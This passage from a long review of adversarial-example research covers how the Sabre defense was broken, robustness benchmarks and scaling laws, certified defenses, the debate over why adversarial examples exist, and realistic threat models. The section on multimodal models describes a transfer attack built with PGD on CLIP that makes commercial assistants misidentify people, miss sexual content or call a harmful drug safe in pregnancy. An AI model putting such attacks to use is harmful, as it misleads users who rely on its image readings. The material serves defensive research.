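Peer reviewers do not reliably enforce the rules, as a case from 2024 shows. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted a paper on Sabre, a defense that cleans an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Sabre's designers claimed it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reduced Sabre's accuracy to 0% by changing one line of the evaluation code.

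Reviewers could have seen some of the problems without running any code. The Sabre paper reported about 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where no defense can do better than guessing. On a set of speech commands, it reported higher accuracy under PGD attack (95.7%) than without an attack (83.6%). GPT-4 identified both errors when Carlini gave it the checklist from the 2019 guide and an image of the paper, and pointed it to the relevant passages. The paper also reported about 30% accuracy for PGD adversarial training on MNIST when it should have been around 90%, which made Sabre's advantage look much larger.

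Sabre's designers claimed that it resisted adaptive attacks, but they had not tried one. They told Carlini they had meant that AutoAttack did no better than PGD. Croce and Hein regarded AutoAttack as a complement to adaptive attacks, so the designers had mistaken the standard minimum test for a full evaluation.

The first break and the three that followed each needed a very small change:

1. The original test used BPDA on the cleaning step, which already had a useful gradient. Carlini removed BPDA.
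2. The designers added a rounding step whose computed slope pointed away from adversarial examples. Carlini used BPDA to bypass it, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.
3. The designers introduced a different rounding step, which made the gradient zero. Carlini left it out while searching for adversarial examples and restored it for the final test. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from an apparent 90% to 0%.
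4. The designers removed the rounding, and PGD now raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of its steps with a minus sign, and accuracy fell to 4%.

The second break was less complete on MNIST, where the attack succeeded on only 21% of digits when every pixel was rounded to black or white. Earlier work suggested, however, that rounding alone would protect the digits at least as well. Carlini had also trained the CIFAR-10 network for that test himself, because the designers had not yet supplied theirs. He did not establish why reversing the steps worked in the fourth break.

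In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated that a one-character change breaks what appears to be the same defense. He argued that researchers know more about testing image classifiers than about any other problem in adversarial machine learning, and that they had written almost 10,000 papers on it. A lack of knowledge across the field therefore does little to explain why Sabre was accepted.

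The Sabre paper alone can't show how often reviewers miss such errors, but Carlini and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

Outside researchers can correct a mistake quickly if they have working code. Carlini broke the third version of Sabre on the day the designers finished releasing it. But when the *AutoAdvExBench* team tried to run defenses from 211 papers with public code, they succeeded with only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated libraries and missing instructions. Researchers also get little academic credit for breaking a single defense, so many published defenses may never face a serious outside attack.

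## How robust have image classifiers become?

The best image classifiers now withstand most attacks in the standard academic tests, though they still seem to make many more mistakes than people do. On CIFAR-10, when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the top network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, up from 44.04% for the MIT network of 2017. An attacker can make the newer network misclassify about a fifth of the images it normally gets right, compared with half for the older one. The top network dates from 2024, and the leaderboard lists nothing newer.

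### What raised accuracy on CIFAR-10

Results from different years are comparable because the leaderboard uses AutoAttack throughout. The table shows some of the steps since the MIT network. The first number in a network's name is its depth in layers and the second is its width relative to a standard network.

| Year | Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
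| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

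CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adding more made a large difference. In the two results from 2020, which come from the same paper and use the same network design, adding real images raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points. Researchers then turned to image generators, which can supply as many new images as training needs. In 2023, 50 million images from a better generator gave a higher score than 100 million had in 2021, which suggests that quality matters as well as quantity, though other details of the training may also have changed.

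Larger networks also helped. In 2021, one team trained three networks on the same 100 million synthetic images. The smallest, an 18-layer network, reached 58.50%, the middle one 63.38% and the largest 66.10%. Even the smallest did slightly better than the much larger 2020 network trained without added data.

Components added to a finished network have worked less well. MeanSparse, for example, suppresses small variations in a network's internal values. It seemed to raise the leading network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, and *VanillaBench*, which relies on AutoAttack scores, lists the modified network as the most robust CIFAR-10 model. But an attack that used BPDA to get around the new component reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without it. On another network, MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy by one point but actually lowered it by about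 two.

CIFAR-10 is also an easy dataset, with only ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, the best network on RobustBench reaches 42.66% at the same budget.

### Where scaling stalls

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more data and larger networks could go. The team, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, trained the 73.71% network. To plan it, they first trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted a formula to the results:

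L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E.

L is the loss under attack combined with some ordinary loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the training runs. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second. If α were 0.5, a network four times as large would halve the first term. E is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

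The formula helped Bartoldson and colleagues plan their training because it indicated that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it had used. With the same training compute, they trained a network less than a third of that size on more images and reached 71.59%, about one point above the previous record.

In the team's long-range forecast, robust accuracy levelled off near 90% even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the team estimated as 3,000 years of work for 25,000 high-end graphics processors. That is hundreds of millions of times more than their best network took, which was a little over 10²¹. An extrapolation this long is a rough guide at best, and a better training method would change it.

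Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether people could do better. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their network had misclassified, and on average got about 64% of them right. If they would also have labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. They did much better on the original versions of these images, so poor image quality in CIFAR-10 explains only part of their mistakes.

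Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. The researchers used the answers of the three people and GPT-4 to judge 727 of the 2,629 images invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people had chosen the same wrong label, in one case because an attacked horse no longer looked like a horse. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

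That implies that a perfect score on the benchmark is impossible, and that published figures somewhat understate how close networks are to people. The 90.46% figure is weak evidence because it comes from three people who all worked on the project, and it assumes they would make no mistakes on images they never labelled. Its match with the formula's 90% could be partly luck. But only 28% of the network's errors were on invalid images, so most of its failures were on pictures that people could still recognize.

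### ImageNet

Researchers usually test ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the budget used for CIFAR-10. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy, up from a previous best of 59.6%. They trained a network with about a billion weights on a collection of more than a billion captioned web images.

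PGD training at that scale would normally take too much compute. The team, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, did most of the training on shrunken images with weak attacks, then used full-size images and stronger attacks in a much shorter second stage. They estimated that using full-size images and stronger attacks throughout would have taken about twenty times as much compute.

Larger networks gained little robustness unless the training data grew too. When the researchers trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images alone, switching to a larger network that took more than three times the compute raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. On a collection ten times larger, the same switch added 2.2 points. They saw no sign of a plateau, but their largest runs were far below the scale at which the CIFAR-10 formula levels off.

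The billion-weight network also resisted kinds of change it wasn't trained on. It kept 70.4% accuracy against changes of L2 size up to 2, while the best earlier network trained for L∞ robustness kept 56.2%.

Greater robustness has not made classifiers categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. One might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

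The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be about half because each picture was designed to make two of the classifiers disagree, so whichever label a person chose, only one of the two agreed. Reznik and colleagues treat this result as evidence of misalignment, but their tests of 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the pictures, provide better evidence. Those classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs, since the pictures were deliberately difficult.

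### Proof instead of attack

All these robust accuracies are upper limits, whereas certified robustness gives a proven lower limit.

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang at Stanford published a method for proving that small pixel changes cannot alter a network's answer. Suppose a network scores "7" higher than "1" by 2, and an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 0.1. If the absolute slopes of that lead with respect to each pixel value add up to at most 15 for every image the attacker could produce, the lead can fall by at most 0.1 × 15, or 1.5, so "7" still scores higher than "1". The largest possible sum is hard to find, so they computed an upper bound on it, using a type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently, and trained the network to keep this bound low. For a two-layer network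 on MNIST, they proved that no attack changing each pixel value by at most 0.1 could cause more than 35% error.

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon instead tracked every output that an attacked image could produce. Most networks contain units that pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. This makes the exact set of outputs hard to compute, so Wong and Kolter enclosed it in a larger set with a simpler shape. For example, if a unit's input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, an input of 0 produces 0, but the simpler shape allows any output from 0 to 0.5. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, no attack can succeed. They proved that their MNIST network's error could not exceed 5.8% at the same budget of 0.1.

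Both methods worked less well on larger networks, because the slack in the bounds builds up from layer to layer. Training a network to have tight bounds also restricts what it can learn. RobustBench lists one network with a robustness proof for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack, and the proof guarantees at least 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, about the same as the MIT network's accuracy under attack.

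### Randomized smoothing

In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter, also at Carnegie Mellon, gave a robustness guarantee that does not depend on a network's internal structure. Their paper, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved stronger bounds for an idea that other researchers had already used. The method makes many copies of an image and adds different random noise to each, drawn for every pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An ordinary classifier labels the copies, and the most common label is the answer.

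Let A be the most common label, with probability at least pA, and let every other label have probability at most pB. The proof asks how much damage a change with an L2 size of r could do to any classifier with these probabilities:

1. Before the attack, the noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the image. The attack moves the whole cloud by a distance r without changing its shape.
2. The attack does the most damage if the classifier gives label A to the parts of the space that lose the most probability when the cloud moves. How much a point loses depends only on its position along the direction of the move, so in the worst case A occupies everything behind a flat boundary.
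3. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For A to start with probability pA, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of the cloud's centre. After the move, the distance is r shorter, so the probability of A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).
4. The worst case for a rival label B is the reverse. It occupies everything beyond a flat boundary on the far side, and its probability rises from pB to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ).
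5. Label A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ.

Solving the last condition for r gives the certified radius:

radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64, which is 0.25 × 2.56, because Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28 in a table of the normal distribution. In the worst case, both labels have a probability of one half at that distance.

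Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a cautious lower estimate and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities but makes the images harder to classify. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically shifts each pixel value by half the range from black to white.

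On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy within an L2 radius of 0.5, counting only images that were classified correctly and had a certified radius of at least 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr, Kolter and others raised the figure to 71% in 2022, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. They removed the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and then used a standard classifier. PixelDefend and other defenses that cleaned images had failed in the 2018 audit, but this cleaning step did not invalidate the guarantee, because the proof holds for any classifier, including one that cleans its input first.

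The certified changes are small. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 pixel values, so an L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly across them shifts each one by a third of a brightness step. The usual L∞ budget of 4/255 allows L2 changes of up to 6.1, roughly ten times the radius in the worked example. A certified accuracy of 71% in L2 therefore cannot be compared with Wang and colleagues' 71.0% in L∞.

A certificate also covers only a specific image and a specific kind of change. It gives no protection if an attacker rotates the picture, puts a sticker on the object or tampers with the training data. It does not show that the label is right either, since a classifier can provably give the same wrong label throughout the range of changes covered.

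### Models that read images and text

Current systems that answer questions about images still have the original weakness. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran PGD against two models with public weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, and both became less accurate. Llama was less accurate than LLaVA on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack, particularly when the attack could change the image more. A different attack might work better on Llama, so this result doesn't establish that Llama is more robust.

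Commercial models are harder to attack directly because their weights are secret. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich, including Tramèr, relied on transfer instead. They ran ordinary PGD against public versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, then showed the altered images to commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2.

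An attack counted as successful if the model responded as though it had seen something else while the picture still looked right to a human. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or miss sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. In another demonstration, an altered image led a model to say that a drug known to cause birth defects was generally safe in pregnancy.

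Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help against this attack, because the model's answer matches what it perceives. But if someone simply asks who died today, an altered image will not make a model with access to current news say that a celebrity has died. Zhang and colleagues regarded their success rates as lower bounds, because they used only well-known methods and a determined attacker could test many images before using one.

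Adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers are much harder to fool in this way. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports tests on four of them. AutoAttack, which had full access to the networks, succeeded on 26% to 28% of images, while four transfer attacks succeeded on about 1% or fewer. The tests differ too much from those on commercial models to compare the rates directly, but the contrast suggests that the commercial models lack much of the protection that adversarial training gives classifiers.

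## Why do adversarial examples exist, and does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial examples exist at least partly because ordinary training teaches networks to use faint patterns that predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) provided the main evidence for this account. Some adversarial examples have other causes. A network that stops using these patterns usually loses some accuracy, though more training data has recovered much of the loss on CIFAR-10.

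### Useful patterns that break easily

Ilyas and colleagues, all at MIT, used "feature" for any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the most damaging allowed change to every image:

E[ min_{δ∈S} y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.8 for a feature that responds to the shape of an animal's ears and 0.1 for one that responds to a faint texture. If an attacker can lower either average by 0.3, the ear feature falls to 0.5 and remains useful, but the texture feature falls to −0.2 and points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features because it optimizes for accuracy without favoring patterns that people can see.

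### Removing the fragile features

In the first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a different image at random and adjusted its pixels until the two images had nearly the same representation in the last inner layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. The adjusted image should contain the features that the robust network used, while its other features came from an unrelated picture and no longer predicted the label. They then trained a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way. The table gives the new network's accuracy on the normal test set.

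| Training | Clean | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the training method alone does not explain the weakness. The last row shows that the rebuilding procedure does not produce robustness by itself. But the experiment required an already robust network, and the new network gained only part of that network's robustness.

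### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment kept only the fragile features. For each image, the researchers chose a target label and used PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to alter the image so that an ordinary network would give it that label. They stored the altered image under the target label. To a person, the training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked "frog". The researchers then trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

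When the targets were chosen at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. When the target was always the next class in the list, it reached 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The training set with fixed targets provides the stronger test. Every dog in it is labeled "frog", so a network that learned the visible shapes would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero. The network trained on this set instead gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the next label in the list 16.2% of the time. The tiny changes that caused dogs to be classified as frogs must therefore have contained information about real frogs. When the researchers used a robust network to make the changes, a network trained on the resulting images gave the true label 5.8% of the time and the next label 65.5% of the time.

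The account would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile features, so a change that reverses those features in one network should affect the others. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled set, the designs that learned more from it were also more vulnerable to adversarial examples built against the original network.

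### Bugs as well as features

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment on the paper. According to Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first but reproduced the fixed-target result with their own code.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the altered images also contained faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier that could use only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets, so such traces could explain a good part of the original 63.3%. With fixed targets it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the original 43.7% is still evidence for fragile features.

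Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fooled one network while ten others still favoured the true label. They fooled their target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD examples transferred 52.1% of the time. This showed that they exploited quirks of one network. A network trained on them with their wrong labels had 2.5% accuracy on the real test set, so they contained almost nothing useful about the classes.

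Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD also qualifies the MIT result. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, the new network gave the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the true label 23.7%, so it learned the fragile features but relied more on the visible ones.

He also showed that adversarial examples can arise even when the data contain no fragile features. In his toy task, each image is all black or all white with faint noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are centred on −1 and +1, so a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9. But when he trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image.

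Another objection came from Eric Wallace, who found that a network trained only on another network's mistakes also does well on real images. The MIT experiment might therefore be one case of a general way networks learn from wrong labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that this fits their account, because the second network could learn something general from the mistakes only if they reflected useful features. They added that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise treats "adversarial bugs" as a separate kind of adversarial example.

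If the MIT account is right even for some adversarial examples, correcting a network's errors one at a time will not remove the weakness. Better training might eliminate the quirks that Nakkiran exploited, but the fragile patterns would still predict labels, so networks would still learn them. The weakness reflects a mismatch between what networks use and what people use. People decide which changes to an input should not matter, and ordinary training gives the network no information about that decision, though adversarial training provides it for one kind of change.

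The same mismatch limits how well people can understand these networks, because an explanation that shows only recognizable patterns leaves out some of what the network used. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that fragile patterns are hard to separate from recognizable ones because they are often small details entangled with larger, recognizable shapes.

### How robustness can conflict with accuracy

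Giving up a useful pattern can make a classifier less accurate. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that this loss is unavoidable in an artificial task. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one reliable feature and many weak ones. The reliable feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

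With η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the correct sign only 51% of the time. The average of 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so it has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the reliable feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average of the weak features then has the correct sign only 0.1% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature keeps 95% accuracy.

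Combining the features in some cleverer way doesn't help. After the attack, an example whose reliable feature is correct looks exactly like an unaltered example of the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. A classifier that gets one of them right must get the other wrong. If it has 99% clean accuracy, it makes mistakes on at most 1% of examples, which is a fifth of the 5% with a wrong reliable feature. It can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the attacked examples whose reliable feature is correct. Since these are 95% of the total, its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, if p is the probability that the reliable feature is correct and δ the clean error rate, the limit is

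robust accuracy ≤ δ·p/(1 − p).

At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%. Unlimited data would not change this, because the conflict lies in the task itself.

Photographs may not resemble this task, but *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar conflict between accuracy and robustness among 18 ImageNet models. By one of its formulas, the L∞ distance to an adversarial example falls from about 0.046 for a model with 60% accuracy to 0.016 for one with 80%. But people recognize photographs both accurately and robustly, which suggests that a good classifier can be both. Ilyas and colleagues also described an artificial task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only robust training finds it.

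### Robust learning can need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness can also require more training data. In their model, each of two classes is a round cloud of points in d dimensions, with the clouds centred at opposite points. One training example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with ε²√d.

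Noise in the training examples gives the attacker something to exploit. Suppose an example has 10,000 inputs, each with an average of +1 or −1 depending on the class, plus noise with standard deviation 5. The simplest linear classifier uses one training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights.

1. For a new example, the score in favour of the correct class averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600. The classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.
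2. An attacker who can change each input by 0.25 lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. Noise makes the average absolute weight about 4.1, so the score falls by about 10,200 and accuracy drops to about half.
3. Averaging four training examples cancels some of the noise and reduces the average absolute weight to about 2.2. The same attack now lowers the score by only about 5,400, and accuracy stays above 99%.

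Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better in this model. They also found signs of a data shortage on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network fitted its training images almost perfectly under attack but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images. The gap between training and test robustness was small on MNIST, which they explained with a second model. When inputs take only two values, as MNIST pixels nearly do, thresholds like those in the MIT group's digit network make the extra data unnecessary.

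The data-shortage and fragile-features explanations are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that a network gets less usable information from each image if it must ignore fragile features, so it should need more images.

Later CIFAR-10 results support this. In the 2020 comparison on RobustBench, the added real images improved robust accuracy and also raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%. The 2024 record-holder has 93.7% clean accuracy, which is 1.5 points below the MIT group's wide, ordinarily trained network of 2017. The group's robust network was 7.9 points below that same network. An ordinary network trained with as much data and computing power as the 2024 one would probably be more accurate than the 2017 ordinary network, so robustness likely reduces clean accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

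However, more data does not always narrow the difference. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when the training set was small, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when the set was large. The kind of image may also matter. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on more hard examples raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

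Other recent theory studies how networks learn features during training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) credits two papers by Li and Li (2025) with explaining how adversarial training produces robust features and how memorizing training examples hurts robust accuracy on new examples. It also proposes an explanation for why a network trained to imitate a very robust one may fail to become more robust.

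### Linearity, geometry and crowded features

Ilyas and colleagues accepted that Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity argument helps explain why FGSM works. But they objected that classifiers that are less linear are not more robust, and that some adversarial examples lie where the network is far from linear.

Other researchers attributed adversarial examples to the number of dimensions in the input. They proved that, for some kinds of data, any decision boundary must pass close to most inputs, so no classifier could be robust. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this can't be the whole explanation for standard image collections, because adversarial training produces fairly robust classifiers on them.

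A newer geometric account concerns the network instead of the data. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, 2026) studied the set of images a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10. A set that extends in nearly every direction lies close to almost any image. In a simplified calculation, the squared distance from a random image to the set was about 500 for a low-dimensional set and about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

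Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, but this correlation doesn't show that high dimension causes vulnerability. If slightly altered noise is enough to make a network confident, the samples will vary in nearly every dimension, so measuring dimension may partly be another way of measuring the vulnerability it is meant to explain.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition inside the network, which means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. For example, if 50 features each overlap by 0.05 with the one for "frog", raising each of the 50 by 0.1 adds 0.005 per feature to "frog", or 0.25 in total. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate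 many together.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a full-sized image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only indirectly, because no method exists for controlling superposition in such a network.

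Superposition and fragile features may be parts of the same explanation of adversarial examples. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. The researchers tested this on artificial data whose fragile features they had chosen in advance, and the network dropped exactly those features.

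## Were small pixel changes a realistic threat?

Small pixel changes poorly describe what most attackers do. Attackers usually have easier methods, and there is little evidence that any of them compute gradients to fool the classifiers companies use. Many researchers accept this but still value robustness to changes bounded by an Lp norm (the family that includes L∞, L2 and L0), because they can define and test it precisely.

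### Toy games

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made the most detailed case against the standard tests. The five authors came from Google Brain and Princeton and included Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method. They argued that most papers on defenses studied "abstract, toy games" tied to no specific security concern. In the usual game, the attacker receives a randomly chosen test image and may change it by at most ε. Well over fifty papers used these rules, often citing security as the motivation, but hardly any described a real system that someone would attack this way. They did not apply this criticism to older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, which had begun with real opponents.

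They proposed describing attackers by how freely they can choose the input, and distinguished five cases:

- Indistinguishable change: the attacker receives an image and must alter it so that a person can't tell it from the original.
- Content-preserving change: the attacker may alter the image visibly but must keep its content. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
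- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a genuine input.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a payload, such as the advertisement in a spam message or working malicious code.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all, like a thief trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone.

The paper illustrates content-preserving changes with a pirate who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that compares streams with the original broadcast. The match must remain watchable, but viewers who haven't paid will put up with strange cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. These viewers want the stream to get through, so the pirate has no reason to hide the changes from them. Pirates were already using such tricks.

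Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. A less visible change might escape detection for longer, but an attacker who couldn't make one could still make a visible change. The attack by Zhang and colleagues on commercial models that read images is closer to such an example, because the altered picture must look right to people while the model identifies it as something else. But a visible change would also work if it aroused no suspicion.

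The norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel is barely noticeable, but it turns some pixels along the edges from black to white, so the change has an L∞ size of nearly 1, more than three times the usual limit for digits. Of two images at the same L2 distance from a photograph, one can look almost perfect and the other badly damaged.

### Easier ways to attack

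Papers on defenses often mentioned an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that this attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either would work in any light and require no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Similarly, someone trying to enter a guarded building as another person would want a disguise that fools the guard as well as the camera.

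They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. PGD training had lowered the accuracy of the MIT group's wide CIFAR-10 network on unmodified images, so this attacker would need about 8 images on average to fool it, compared with about 21 for the ordinarily trained version. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that researchers should assume any defense that increases ordinary errors makes a system less secure.

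Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and the paper includes his objection. He argued that the number of errors often matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method reliably finds errors that make up a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. He thought designers should weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy according to how often they expect attacks.

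The MIT results can illustrate his approach. If a share q of the images come from an attacker using 20-step PGD, the overall accuracy in percent is

ordinary network: 95.2 − 91.7q

robust network: 87.3 − 41.5q.

The robust network does better once q exceeds about 0.16, or 16% of images. That share is high for many uses. But the calculation counts every error equally, and a successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

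Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MIT group's MNIST network against visible changes that left the digit readable. When they altered only background pixels outside a narrow margin around the digit, accuracy fell to 0%. They then drew a line at a random angle across each digit, without using any knowledge of the network, and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. Mądry and colleagues had claimed robustness only to L∞ changes of up to 0.3, so neither result contradicts their claim, but that robustness gave little protection against other simple changes. Raising the limit wouldn't have solved the problem, because any limit high enough to cover the background changes would also have covered images of other digits.

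### Is Lp robustness a minimum requirement?

Carlini and colleagues answered this criticism in their 2019 evaluation guide, which Goodfellow also co-wrote. They agreed that the Lp threat model is "highly limited" and that passing an Lp test does not make a network robust to realistic attacks. But they thought a network that fails the test will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic threat models too. They therefore considered Lp robustness a useful problem, with a precise definition that allows principled comparisons.

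Their inference depends on what the real attacker can do. Let S be the set of changes within the Lp budget, R the set of changes open to the real attacker, and f equal to 1 if the network's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If R contains all of S, then

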